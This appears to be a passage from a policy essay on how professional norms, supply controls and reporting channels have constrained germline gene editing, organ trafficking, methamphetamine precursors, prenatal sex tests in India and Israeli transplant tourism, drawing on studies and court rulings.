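He Jiankui's team submitted its manuscript on the gene-edited twins to *Nature* by about 19 November 2018. Three people told MIT Technology Review that the editors had at first considered it worth sending to reviewers. The editors cancelled the review on 26 November, the day after the story became public. According to a person who saw some of the correspondence, they explained that He's university had denied knowing about the work. If these accounts are right, the editors did not reject the manuscript simply because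 it was about gene-edited babies.

He Jiankui's publicist then approached bioRxiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Its editors warned that they might reject anything illegal or unethical and asked for 48 hours to decide, but they never heard from him again. JAMA then sent the manuscript to 11 expert reviewers, about three times the usual number. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, said the journal rejected it in January 2019.

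The refusals kept He from publishing in a leading journal, but they came too late to protect the twins, and nearly two million people still watched his Hong Kong talk online. They also made it harder for other scientists to learn from his mistakes. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist who saw the manuscript before the news broke, found signs in the data that the editing had gone wrong, and he argued for making the contents public for that reason.

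In 2019 a panel of experts proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) register all gene-editing experiments and that journals refuse papers from unregistered ones. WHO opened a registry that August (Brennan, 2019, *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Such a rule could restrain researchers in advance, but only if journals require registration before a pregnancy begins. He Jiankui registered his trial after the twins were born, and *Nature* was apparently still willing to consider the paper.

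### What stopped Denis Rebrikov

Denis Rebrikov, chief geneticist at Russia's largest state-run fertility clinic, announced in June 2019 that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too. *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) quotes his response to efforts to ban such work: "We can't stop progress with words on paper." He first planned to edit the embryos of women whose HIV did not respond to drugs, but could not find any who wanted a child. He then turned to deaf couples in which both partners had two faulty copies of a gene called GJB2, so that all their children would be deaf.

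His colleagues were slow to object. *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) reports that when he described his laboratory experiments to an audience of 500 in Kazan in October 2018, all the questions were technical. Egor Prokhortchouk, a genomics specialist, found the lack of objections strange and prompted a meeting about the plan in July 2019. Critics there and elsewhere argued that CRISPR was too error-prone. Hearing specialists added that children with this mutation do well with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve.

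Russian law did not clearly forbid the experiment. But in October the health ministry called granting permission "premature and irresponsible" and referred to WHO's expert committee, which took the same view. Igor Korobko, a ministry official, doubted that its ethics committee would approve a trial and said that WHO's recommendation meant a lot to Russia. Scientific American's *Russian "CRISPR Baby" Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs* reported that Rebrikov had promised not to transfer an edited embryo without the regulator's permission.

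The international norm therefore did constrain Rebrikov, because the ministry respected it and he had agreed to obey the ministry. But he also had other problems. Of the five couples he had found, he had met only one by October 2019, and the woman put off further treatment to get a cochlear implant. Spasskaya (2021), in *News of the "deaf project"*, reported that nobody was willing to go ahead by May 2021. The team had no eggs with the mutation, so it was practising on embryos without it, trying to introduce the mutation it eventually wanted to repair. CRISPR cut the gene efficiently, but the embryos hardly ever took up the new sequence. In the first round, every embryo had also lost one copy of chromosome 13 or a large piece of it. A member of the team thought they needed two more years.

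So even with a permit, Rebrikov would have had no sound embryo to implant. The ministry's refusal may have kept him from trying with an unsound one, but the case is weak evidence that norms can stop a determined scientist. Rebrikov had made his plan public and was prepared to wait for an answer, whereas He Jiankui had hidden his from the authorities.

### Companies that want the norm to change

The scandal led to stricter statements for a while. In March 2019 WHO's committee called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed but did not recommend a moratorium, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*. Several prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, did call for one in *Nature*. The organisers of the 2023 summit in London wrote that researchers had not established safety and that society had not finished debating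 the matter. In May 2025 the leaders of three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks.

Investors, however, were by then moving to fund embryo editing. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss the future of reproduction, including embryo editing, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, announced that he wanted to invest in the technology. He later invested in a start-up called Preventive. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, co-founded another, first called Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions".

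WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported in April 2026 that Manhattan Genomics and another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, had shut down. Tie immediately founded a successor, Origin Genomics, which promises to operate only in the United States and obey its laws. It cannot start a pregnancy with an edited embryo unless Congress drops the budget clause that blocks trials, a clause Manhattan Genomics had openly campaigned to revise. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

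Supporters of embryo editing start with couples who can't avoid passing on a serious disease by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, because all their embryos would inherit it. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for people already born often cost millions. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would begin with these couples and might later help women who produce very few embryos. But Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told the Berkeley meeting that germline modification was "only for enhancement". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the organisers, hopes that a more intelligent generation could keep AI from destroying humanity.

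Critics reply that very few couples need embryo editing. Researchers who looked at 19 genetic diseases estimated in 2019 that it could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. More couples might benefit elsewhere, including perhaps 200 in India at risk of passing on beta thalassemia in every pregnancy and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa at risk of passing on sickle cell disease. Doctors also cannot check an embryo fully, because CRISPR may change some cells and not others, and they can safely remove only a few for testing. The child could pass any mistake on to later generations. Greely told Stein (2025) that when start-ups move fast and break things in this field, "the things you are breaking are babies". Benjamin Hurlbut worries that parents who dislike the technology would feel obliged to use it once others did.

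Both sides cite public opinion. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that majorities in all 20 countries studied supported gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth. But in 16 of those countries, most people considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so a company can't claim much of a mandate. Only a small number of couples have no alternative to editing, so a company that needs to make a profit will probably have to sell to people who could choose a healthy embryo without it, or to parents who want an enhanced child. Berry acknowledges this.

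Laboratory research has meanwhile moved closer to what these companies need. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited two places in the DNA of single-cell human embryos, without starting a pregnancy. They used base editing, which can change DNA without cutting both strands and so avoids some of the damage that CRISPR causes. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for parents, supported the work. The gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor said that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Yet scientists had been editing embryos in the laboratory for a decade, and the 2015 recommendation, as Greely read it, did not cover that work, so if such an agreement existed, its members had never settled what it covered.

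No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so the central prohibition still holds. But people who want to end it no longer seem to suffer much professionally. Preventive's advisers include a co-inventor of prime editing, a newer form of CRISPR. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, hosted an online debate between Tie and a Harvard law professor. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* accused the institute of lending her credibility, and quoted Tie's remark that early start-ups don't typically get such opportunities. Companies that argue their case in public are much easier to watch than He Jiankui was, though, and they might become more secretive if everyone refused to talk to them.

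### Surgeons and their licences

Transplant doctors put their norm in writing in 2008, when participants from dozens of countries adopted the Declaration of Istanbul at a summit held by The Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology. The declaration condemns organ trafficking and transplant tourism, and calls for countries to ban brokering and penalise doctors who screen donors or transplant organs for the trade. It has no legal force, but a hospital or a national society can adopt it as a rule for its members. Many transplant doctors had previously regarded the trade as rare and confined to poor countries, according to an article in The Conversation.

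The same article describes professional sanctions against surgeons who work with traffickers as "non existent", and proposes that these surgeons lose their licences and be barred from transplant conferences. This slightly overstates the case, since Britain's General Medical Council struck off one of the doctors in the 1989 London case. But a medical board usually needs proof that the surgeon knew about the payment, and a surgeon can avoid knowing by asking few questions. Levy Izhak Rosenbaum, a broker who supplied respected American hospitals, said he found it easy to invent cover stories for his donors.

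Losing a licence could be a much larger penalty than the legal penalty. For the hypothetical surgeon with $100,000 to gain, the maximum American sentence and fine were equivalent to losing $1.05 million. If he also expects to lose his licence, and with it $400,000 a year for 15 years, the total penalty is $7.05 million, and the chance of punishment needed to deter him falls from about 9.5% to about 1.4%. This calculation ignores that people discount later income, and it assumes that the board always acts.

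Doctors who treat organ buyers after the transplant could provide better evidence against surgeons, but medical confidentiality makes it hard for them to report what they know. Breaking a confidence is usually easier to justify to prevent serious harm than to punish a past crime. The same broker and surgeon may be about to recruit another seller, which is a reason to report them. A doctor could report only the hospital, the surgeon and the date, without naming the patient. This would protect most patients, though investigators might still identify the buyer if the hospital had treated few foreigners that month.

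A report before the trip could protect the seller too. But it would betray a patient who has not yet done anything illegal, and other patients would soon learn not to mention their plans. Doctors could then no longer warn them about infections and botched operations, and those warnings might deter some buyers without any report.

### An office to report to

Scientists who hear of a forbidden experiment are rarely bound by patient confidentiality, but they may not know whom to tell. In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (2020), Schaefer, Labude and colleagues argued that scientists have a responsibility to reveal such experiments. They proposed an international reporting channel because it was unclear whom He Jiankui's foreign confidants should have told.

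WHO was already studying the question. In December 2019 MIT Technology Review corrected a statement that WHO was planning a hotline, because WHO had not yet proposed any specific mechanism. In its final reports of 2021, WHO's expert committee recommended a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe genome editing. WHO does not appear to have opened one since. If it has, few scientists are likely to know about it, and a channel they don't know about would not have helped someone like Matthew Porteus.

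Even a well-known reporting channel would need to reach someone with power over the violator. NIH could question UCLA because it funded research there. WHO has no such power over a private clinic, so it would have to pass the report to a national health ministry. China's ministry could probably have stopped He Jiankui in the spring of 2018, but a ministry in a country without a clear rule against embryo editing might have no grounds to act.

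## Controls on drug ingredients and ultrasound machines

Supply controls can hinder a lone violator even when no colleague reports him. Someone who makes methamphetamine at home needs a precursor, and a doctor who sells fetal sex tests needs an ultrasound machine. But the two goods call for different controls. A drug producer uses up the precursor with every batch, so a government can hinder him by interrupting the supply. An ultrasound machine lasts for years, and nearly everything a clinic does with it is legal. India has therefore had to monitor how clinics use their machines as well as who buys them.

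### The 1995 action against precursor suppliers

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013) that making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Few factories do it, and methamphetamine producers can't make the chemicals at home, so they have to divert them from legal trade. In the early 1990s, rogue American chemical companies knowingly sold large quantities to these producers. In mid-1995, the US government moved to cut off this supply.

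Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, examined what happened next in California, using records of drug prices and purity, hospital and treatment centre admissions, drug tests of people under arrest, and arrests. Because the action affected the whole country at once, they had no unaffected state for comparison. They had to rely on how abruptly each measure changed and on whether the figures for other drugs changed too.

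The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55%, and felony methamphetamine arrests halved. Hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not change, so a general decline in drug use is unlikely to explain these changes. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

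Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) report in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a review of 26 studies, that the price increase lasted only four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were back near their old levels within 18 months.

In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) had already questioned how much precursor controls achieve. They compared other national data with the results of another 2003 study, which had found sharp falls in hospital admissions after three federal precursor rules, one of which took effect in August 1995. They found no rise in the price of methamphetamine in 1995. But a four-month rise that was strongest in California could easily disappear in a noisy national series, so this counts less against the controls than it seems to. Their other figures mostly support an effect that year. Emergency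 departments across the country recorded 31% fewer methamphetamine cases, while cases involving other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego the share of male arrestees who tested positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. However, the new rule and the action against the suppliers came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

Reuter and Caulkins also argued that researchers should measure the total effect over time, not only its peak. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of California's normal admissions. That benefit is real but much smaller than the initial drop suggests. A permanent rule also continues to burden lawful businesses and patients after producers have found a way around it.

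### Why it worked and why it stopped working

The size of the shock implies that the suppliers had provided a large share of the market. When many producers depend on a few companies, officials can disrupt all of them without finding any laboratories. Something similar happened in 2007, when Mexican authorities closed a pharmaceutical company that supplied traffickers. According to Giommoni and colleagues, methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. The share of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%, and part of that decline lasted for years.

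Their review covers 37 precursor controls and counts 14 as effective: both closures of rogue companies, five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, and seven of the 25 controls on retail sales. The last figure overstates how well the retail controls worked, because some were counted as effective only because police found fewer laboratories.

Producers don't keep relying on a few suppliers once they know those suppliers are at risk. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg describe how American methamphetamine producers adapted to a series of federal laws. A 1988 law covered precursors in bulk powder but not in processed forms, and a 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. In 1996 Congress tightened the rules for large sales of medicines that contained a precursor, but exempted blister packs. In 2000 it lowered the sale size at which the rules applied and kept the exemption. Each time, producers switched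 to whatever remained unregulated, and many ended up using ordinary cold medicines.

Methamphetamine may be especially hard to control through its ingredients. Its producers can move easily and can often use a different starting chemical, while cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternatives. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical used to make cocaine, and Giommoni and colleagues report that past-year cocaine use then fell by 32%, with little recovery over the next eight years. They caution that if the American rule really disrupted production in South America, cocaine should have become scarcer in every importing country, and researchers have yet to check whether it did.

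### Limits on the sale of cold medicines

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of cold medicines that contained ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required shops to record each buyer in a logbook. In 2006, a federal law applied similar rules nationwide.

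The states acted at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare those that already had restrictions with those that did not yet. This is a stronger design than the one available for 1995. They counted the laboratories that police seized or discovered in each state and month from January 2002 to March 2008, then estimated how the number changed when restrictions began. They allowed for fixed differences between states, for changes that affected all states in the same month and for each state's own trend.

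The restrictions reduced the number of laboratories discovered by 36%, from an average of 14 per state per month to about nine. The effect varied with how much a laboratory could make in one production cycle.

| Laboratory capacity | Fall in discovered laboratories |
|---|---|
| Under 2 ounces | 32% |
| 2 to 8 ounces | 54% |
| 9 ounces or more | 22% (not statistically significant) |

Police find only some laboratories, and the restrictions may have helped them find a larger share, since some departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. In that case, the number of laboratories fell by more than the number of discoveries did. For example, if the number of laboratories fell by 50% while the chance of discovering each one rose by 10%, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

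Yet Dobkin and colleagues found no measurable change in consumption. Workplace drug tests came back positive as often as before, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10%. Hospital tests also showed no significant change, though they were less precise. The price did not rise, and arrests for selling or possessing such drugs did not fall. Purity increased slightly, if it changed at all.

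One reason is that small laboratories did not produce much of the supply. The researchers estimated that the restrictions cut production capacity within a state by about 26%. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, domestic laboratories that made less than ten pounds at a time supplied about 35% of American consumption in 2004. A 26% fall in their output would have reduced the national supply by only about 9%, even if no other producer had made up the loss.

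Mexican producers did replace the lost domestic supply. Giommoni and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, who calculated that the restrictions raised the cost of domestic production by 114% to 190%. The imported share of methamphetamine then rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% near the Mexican border, and from about 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it. Imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the price increase that would otherwise have occurred. The size of the remaining increase is unclear. Giommoni and colleagues list it as 30% to 55% in their table but call it minimal in their text, and Dobkin and colleagues found no increase. The disagreement matters because a 30% rise would be a modest success.

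Limits on shop sales were therefore quite effective against small producers but did not make the drug less available. People who made a few ounces at home couldn't easily buy from foreign chemical suppliers, and many probably gave up, but their customers bought from somebody else. Fewer home laboratories still meant less toxic waste and fewer people living next to a dangerous operation, which Dobkin and colleagues count as a success in itself. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Laboratory seizures fell by at least half, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

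Limits on retail sales should have had their greatest effect in the Czech Republic, where small producers dominated the methamphetamine market. The government tightened its rules in 2009, but Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no subsequent fall in methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings. Organised groups became more involved and brought precursors in from neighbouring countries with weaker rules. The controls seem to have replaced some people working alone with larger, better-connected groups, which may be harder to catch and more violent.

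The global figures also suggest a shift towards large producers. The United Nations drugs office (UNODC) reports in *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* that methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of precursors fell by 85% and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes this to larger laboratories, moves to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of "laboratory". The new definition means the 94% figure is hard to interpret on its own, but the tripling of methamphetamine seizures gives no sign that producers are short of ingredients.

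### How India controls ultrasound machines

India could not restrict ultrasound as tightly as the United States restricted precursors, because pregnant women need it. Doctors use scans to check a fetus's age, whether there are twins, and whether the placenta blocks the way out of the womb. The official form lists 23 accepted reasons for a scan during pregnancy. A scan for one of these reasons may also show the doctor whether the fetus is a girl. The law of 1994, which took effect in 1996, forbids doctors to convey the sex "by words, signs or in any other manner", so a doctor can break it with just a remark or a gesture.

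A clinic must register with a local official or committee, known as the appropriate authority, before it scans pregnant women. In Gurugram, near Delhi, this authority consists of the district's chief government doctor, an official responsible for women's welfare and a government lawyer. Manufacturers and dealers may sell ultrasound machines only to registered buyers and must report their sales, so the government has a register of owners somewhat like those proposed for AI chips.

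The clinic fills in Form F for every scan of a pregnant woman. The form records her name and address, the number and ages of her sons and daughters, who referred her, the reason for the scan and the result. She declares that she does not want to know the sex of the fetus, and the doctor declares that he has neither detected nor disclosed it. Clinics send these forms to the authority by the fifth of the following month and keep their records for two years. The questions about children help officials decide which cases to examine, because a woman with two daughters and no son who has an abortion soon after a scan deserves more attention than a woman expecting her first child.

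A missing or inaccurate form counts as a violation in itself. The law presumes that the doctor broke the ban on sex tests unless he proves otherwise, so nobody has to prove what he told the patient. But a doctor who is careless with forms risks the same three years in prison as one who sells sex tests. Doctors who sell the tests and keep perfect forms are fairly safe.

Inspectors can search clinics and seal their ultrasound machines. Sealing hurts a clinic before any court has convicted anyone, because it stops lawful scans as well as illegal ones. A clinic that makes most of its money from lawful scans therefore risks losing far more than it earns from illegal ones. A methamphetamine producer has no lawful income of this kind to lose. Sealing also hurts clinics that turn out to be innocent, and patients who need lawful scans have to go elsewhere.

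### Decoy patients

Officials can't find an unrecorded scan by checking a clinic's paperwork, so they also send in pregnant women who pretend to want a sex test. The Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Naresh Kumar Garg versus State of Haryana and Ors* (2026) describes one such operation in Gurugram. On 17 September 2015 a woman told the authority that a local doctor was arranging illegal tests. Officials found a pregnant woman at the civil hospital who agreed in writing to help them. The informant telephoned the doctor and said that a relative wanted to know the sex of her fetus. The doctor asked for 25,000 rupees (about $380 at the time).

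The officials supplied the money in 25 notes and recorded their serial numbers. According to the prosecution, the doctor met the two women, took the money and drove them to another clinic while the officials followed. On the way, he told the women that the radiologist there would not ask the patient to sign anything or enter her in the register. After the scan, the officials went in and found the recorded notes in the first doctor's pocket. They found no signed form and no record of the patient.

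More than ten years later, the radiologist had still not been convicted or acquitted on the authority's complaint, although the case against him sounds strong. Six weeks after the raid, the police told a court they had no incriminating evidence against him, and the court discharged him. His lawyers say both women denied he had revealed the sex of the fetus. The authority brought its own complaint in September 2018, and a magistrate summoned him four years later. He then tried to have the complaint thrown out, first in the High Court and then in the Supreme Court.

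His main argument was that only one of the authority's three members had ordered the search. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed that this made the search illegal, because the members have to decide together. But it allowed the prosecution to use what the officials had found, as long as the evidence was relevant and genuine and the trial court examined it with extra care. The court also held that a clinic can be guilty over missing records even if nobody proves that it revealed the sex of a fetus. The complaint against the radiologist could therefore go ahead.

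In *Dr. Ramesh v State of Maharashtra* (June 2026), the Supreme Court of India refused to treat blanks in a doctor's forms as trivial and let the case against him continue. Officials in Maharashtra had seized his ultrasound machine and suspended his centre in 2016 over deficiencies in his records. He later got both the machine and his registration back, but still faced prosecution. He argued that the blanks were inadvertent technical errors, and had earlier blamed the hospital's staff.

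Together, the two rulings make it harder for clinics to escape on technicalities. But they raise the chance of punishment for bad record-keeping more than for revealing a fetus's sex. They also do nothing about the delays, and a penalty imposed 11 years after the offence probably deters very little.

### The silent observer in Kolhapur

Kolhapur, a district of Maharashtra, had only 839 girls for every 1,000 boys when its chief administrator, the Collector, began a campaign against sex tests. Officials found it almost impossible to monitor the district's ultrasound centres properly, according to the Bombay High Court's *Imaging Association vs Union Of India* (2011). The 250 centres together scanned more than 12,000 pregnant women a month. Officials were supposed to inspect each centre every three months, which meant 1,000 visits a year, and to study about 150,000 paper forms.

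The Collector believed that some clinics filled in no form when they performed a sex test, and that others understated the age of the fetus. Doctors can't determine the sex by ultrasound before 12 weeks, so an abortion before then looks less suspicious. In 2010 he asked clinics to attach a recorder, called the "silent observer", to each ultrasound machine. It stores the video from every scan, so officials can compare the number of scans with the number of forms and check whether a fetus was as young as the clinic had written. He also told clinics to submit their forms online within 24 hours. The software rejects a form with blanks, and officials can search thousands of forms for suspicious combinations of entries.

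According to the Collector, all 250 centres installed the recorder at their own expense. But an association of radiologists from another part of the state went to court, arguing that the Collector had no legal authority for either measure, that patients had consented to a doctor's examination but not to officials seeing the images, and that sharing the images was a criminal breach of confidentiality.

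The High Court rejected all three arguments in August 2011. The law already required clinics to keep complete records and let officials inspect them, and the judges thought this covered electronic records too. They also found that the radiologists had misunderstood the device, which has no internet connection and keeps the video in the clinic. An official can view the video only with the Collector's authorisation and a password, and with both the clinic's doctor and an independent expert present. The judges held that the right to privacy is not absolute and that a compelling public interest outweighed it here, but they added limits on which officials could view the images.

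The safeguards address the worry about leaks better than the worry about consent. A pregnant woman who needs a scan in Kolhapur can't refuse the recording, and nothing suggests that most of these women have done anything wrong. The safeguards also depend on officials following their own protocol.

The Collector reported that the district's sex ratio rose from 839 girls per 1,000 boys in May 2010 to 876 in January 2011, and the judges called the results heartwarming. The rise is weak evidence. If the two figures describe births in single months, and the district had about 5,000 births a month, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. There was also no comparison with neighbouring districts, where couples could have gone for a sex test.

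The number of forms is more convincing. Clinics submitted 58% more in May 2011 than in October 2009 (15,597, up from 9,902). The number of pregnant women who needed a scan is unlikely to have risen that much in 19 months. If the true number of scans did not change, clinics had previously failed to report more than a third of them. The recorder and the online forms probably made clinics report more honestly, but a clinic can report a scan and still reveal the sex. The recorder doesn't capture conversation, and it can't record scans on machines the authorities don't know about.

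The Collector also made a serious mistake in his evidence when he told the court that 55.9% of doctors in a survey had admitted submitting absolutely false information. The survey, *A Study on Doctors' Perspective on PNDT Act*, found that 55.9% said they filled in the forms truthfully. Only 2.9% said their information was false, and a worrying 41.2% were not sure. The percentages fit a sample of 34 doctors, so the 2.9% may have been one person.

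### Few convictions

By 2023, 27 years after the law took effect, Indian authorities had brought 3,563 court cases under it and obtained 713 convictions, an average of 132 cases and 26 convictions a year for the whole country. Medical councils had suspended or cancelled the licences of 145 doctors.

Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, cite two estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 sex-selective abortions a year and a contested one of about half a million. Even 50,000 would mean only one conviction for every 1,900 abortions. If each test carried the same chance of punishment, a doctor who earned 25,000 rupees from a test would be deterred only by a penalty worse than losing about 47 million rupees. The maximum fine for a first offence is 10,000 rupees. The real chance per test is probably lower, because some convictions concern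 only records. But a doctor who performs hundreds of tests takes that risk each time.

The loss of a licence should be the greater threat. The law calls for a medical council to strike a doctor off for five years after a first conviction and permanently after a second. A council can also suspend a doctor as soon as a court frames charges. Yet only about one licence has been lost for every five convictions. Some of those convicted were presumably clinic owners or relatives with no licence to lose, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the doctors' survey, about three-quarters did not consider the law's penalties very heavy. Two-thirds thought press coverage of court cases would deter doctors, which fits the evidence that people fear disgrace as well as legal penalties.

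### Whether the ban saved girls

India's sex ratios don't show what effect the law had, because other influences on them were also changing. The census counted 945 girls under seven for every 1,000 boys in 1991, 927 in 2001 and 914 in 2011. While the ban was in force, cheap ultrasound spread and families were having fewer children, so they had fewer chances to have a son without a test. The ratio at birth later improved, from 919 girls per 1,000 boys in the 2015–16 National Family Health Survey to 929 in the 2019–21 survey, still below the natural level of about 950. By then, attitudes to daughters may have changed for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

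Nandi and Deolalikar tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing villages on either side of Maharashtra's border. Maharashtra had banned prenatal sex tests in 1988, so the national law changed little there when it took effect in 1996, while neighbouring states had no effective ban until then. In one of their main comparisons, the child sex ratio fell between 1991 and 2001 by about 27 points in Maharashtra's villages and by only 7 in villages in the neighbouring states. The 20-point difference barely changed when they adjusted for literacy, caste, farmland, schools, health services and other characteristics.

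In their rural comparisons with significant results, the law raised the ratio by roughly 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys. They calculated that without it there would have been at least 106,000 fewer girls in the countryside. Most of their comparisons of towns showed no significant effect, though the largest, covering the whole country, showed an increase of about 14 girls per 1,000 boys. They also found no significant effect in villages right beside the Maharashtra border. They suggest that couples in Maharashtra had been crossing the border for tests until the national law came in, so the law affected both sides. This would be a clear case of displacement, but the border villages would also show no effect if the law did nothing.

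The method assumes that without the national law, the ratio in the neighbouring states would have fallen as fast as in Maharashtra. Nandi and Deolalikar admit that their evidence for this is inconclusive. Maharashtra's ratio might have fallen faster because the state was richer and its families got access to ultrasound sooner, in which case the method would attribute to the law a difference it did not cause. Many of the children counted in 2001 were born before the national ban took effect, which would instead make its effect look too small.

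Comparing families avoids part of this problem. Parents rarely abort a first pregnancy because of the sex of the fetus, so whether the first child is a girl is largely chance. Those who have a daughter first are much more likely to use a sex test later. The International Economic Association's *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* describes research that found the bans had no effect on firstborn children but made later children more likely to be girls in families with a firstborn daughter. Because the effect appeared only in the families where researchers would expect it, it is good evidence that the bans changed behaviour.

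Other researchers have found no effect. Nandi and Deolalikar mention an analysis of five rounds of national surveys that found no significant change in the odds of having a boy. *Missing Girls in India*, which used hospital birth records, reported 855 girls per 1,000 boys before the law took effect and 865 in 2005, and concluded that the law had little impact. But the margin of error for 2005 ranged from 814 to 918, so an improvement of 20 points, like the one Nandi and Deolalikar found, would be far too small to detect.

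The ban therefore probably prevented some sex-selective abortions, but not most. Even this effect is somewhat surprising given how few convictions there were. Perhaps many doctors stopped offering tests simply because the tests had become illegal, while those who continued could charge more.

Preventing an abortion does not make parents want a daughter, and Nandi and Deolalikar warn that unwanted girls may get less food and medical care. The research on firstborn daughters also found unintended effects on children's health and education. Because Nandi and Deolalikar counted children up to age six, their estimate already accounts for girls who were born because of the ban but died young, but it doesn't measure how well the survivors lived.

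### The cost to rural patients

Tabaie (2017), in *Stopping female feticide in India*, regards the restriction of ultrasound as a failure that also did unintended harm. Registration, record-keeping and the risk of prosecution are a nuisance for a large city hospital, but they can deter a small rural clinic from offering scans at all. The restrictions are especially awkward for portable machines. A nurse could carry one from village to village to find women who need to give birth in a hospital, but she could also use it to sell sex tests, and an inspector would have trouble finding her. India therefore allows portable machines only under narrow conditions, such as for inpatients at a registered clinic or in a mobile unit that also provides other medical services.

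The fear of abuse has some basis. In one of their analyses, Nandi and Deolalikar found that having a private doctor or community health worker in a village was associated with 3 to 8 fewer girls per 1,000 boys, presumably because couples could get tests and abortions more easily. But women with dangerous pregnancies need the same doctors and machines. Officials can count the forms they collect and the machines they seal, but nobody records how many women died because the nearest scanner was too far away.

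## Removing the payment for organs bought abroad

Many Israeli patients could afford a kidney transplant abroad only because an insurer paid part of the bill. Such a transplant costs far more than methamphetamine or a fetal sex test, which most people who want them can pay for themselves. In 2008 Israel forbade insurers to pay for *transplant tourism*, which means traveling abroad for a transplant with a bought organ. The number of Israelis who had a kidney transplant abroad fell from 143 in 2007 to 35 in 2011.

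### How insurers came to pay

Kidneys were scarce in Israel. Patients waited more than four years for one in 2006, according to Orr's *International norms, local worlds*, and only about half of the families agreed when doctors asked for a dead relative's organs. Surgeons take most organs from brain-dead donors, whom some rabbis do not consider dead.

Israelis get basic medical insurance through four public health funds, which could reimburse treatment abroad that a patient could not get at home. In *The rise and decline of Israel's participation in the global organ trade*, Efrat (2013) attributes the decision to cover bought kidneys to the pleas of desperate patients and the wish to save money. A patient with a working kidney no longer needs dialysis, so a fund could save money even after paying much of the transplant's cost.

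Brokers built a business on these reimbursements. *Mr Tati's Holiday and João's Safari* (Scheper-Hughes, 2011) describes Moshe Tati, a sanitation worker in Jerusalem whose doctor considered him too weak after a heart attack for a kidney transplant. Tati went to Turkey with a broker who said "it's not legal, it's not illegal". Such trips cost between $145,000 and $180,000. Tati's insurance provided about $58,000 and his co-workers also donated money, but he still had to borrow about $33,000 from a bank. Without the insurance payment, he would have had to borrow about $91,000. He had another heart attack after the operation, and the kidney failed.

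Some insurers apparently did more than reimburse patients. In 2005, an insurer told a patient of the heart surgeon Jacob Lavee to go to China within two weeks for a heart transplant on a specific date. A heart donor has to die first, so someone in China must have known when that would happen. In *The impact of the use of organs from executed prisoners in China*, Lavee (2013) recalls that he investigated, concluded that the organs came from prisoners, and began a campaign to stop Israeli insurers from paying for such transplants.

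In March 2006 the health ministry instructed the funds not to cover transplants that involved organ trafficking. The instruction seems to have had little effect. Doctors said Israelis were still going to China for organs, Ynet News reported in *Doctors*. The number of kidney transplants abroad hardly fell the following year.

### What the 2008 law changed

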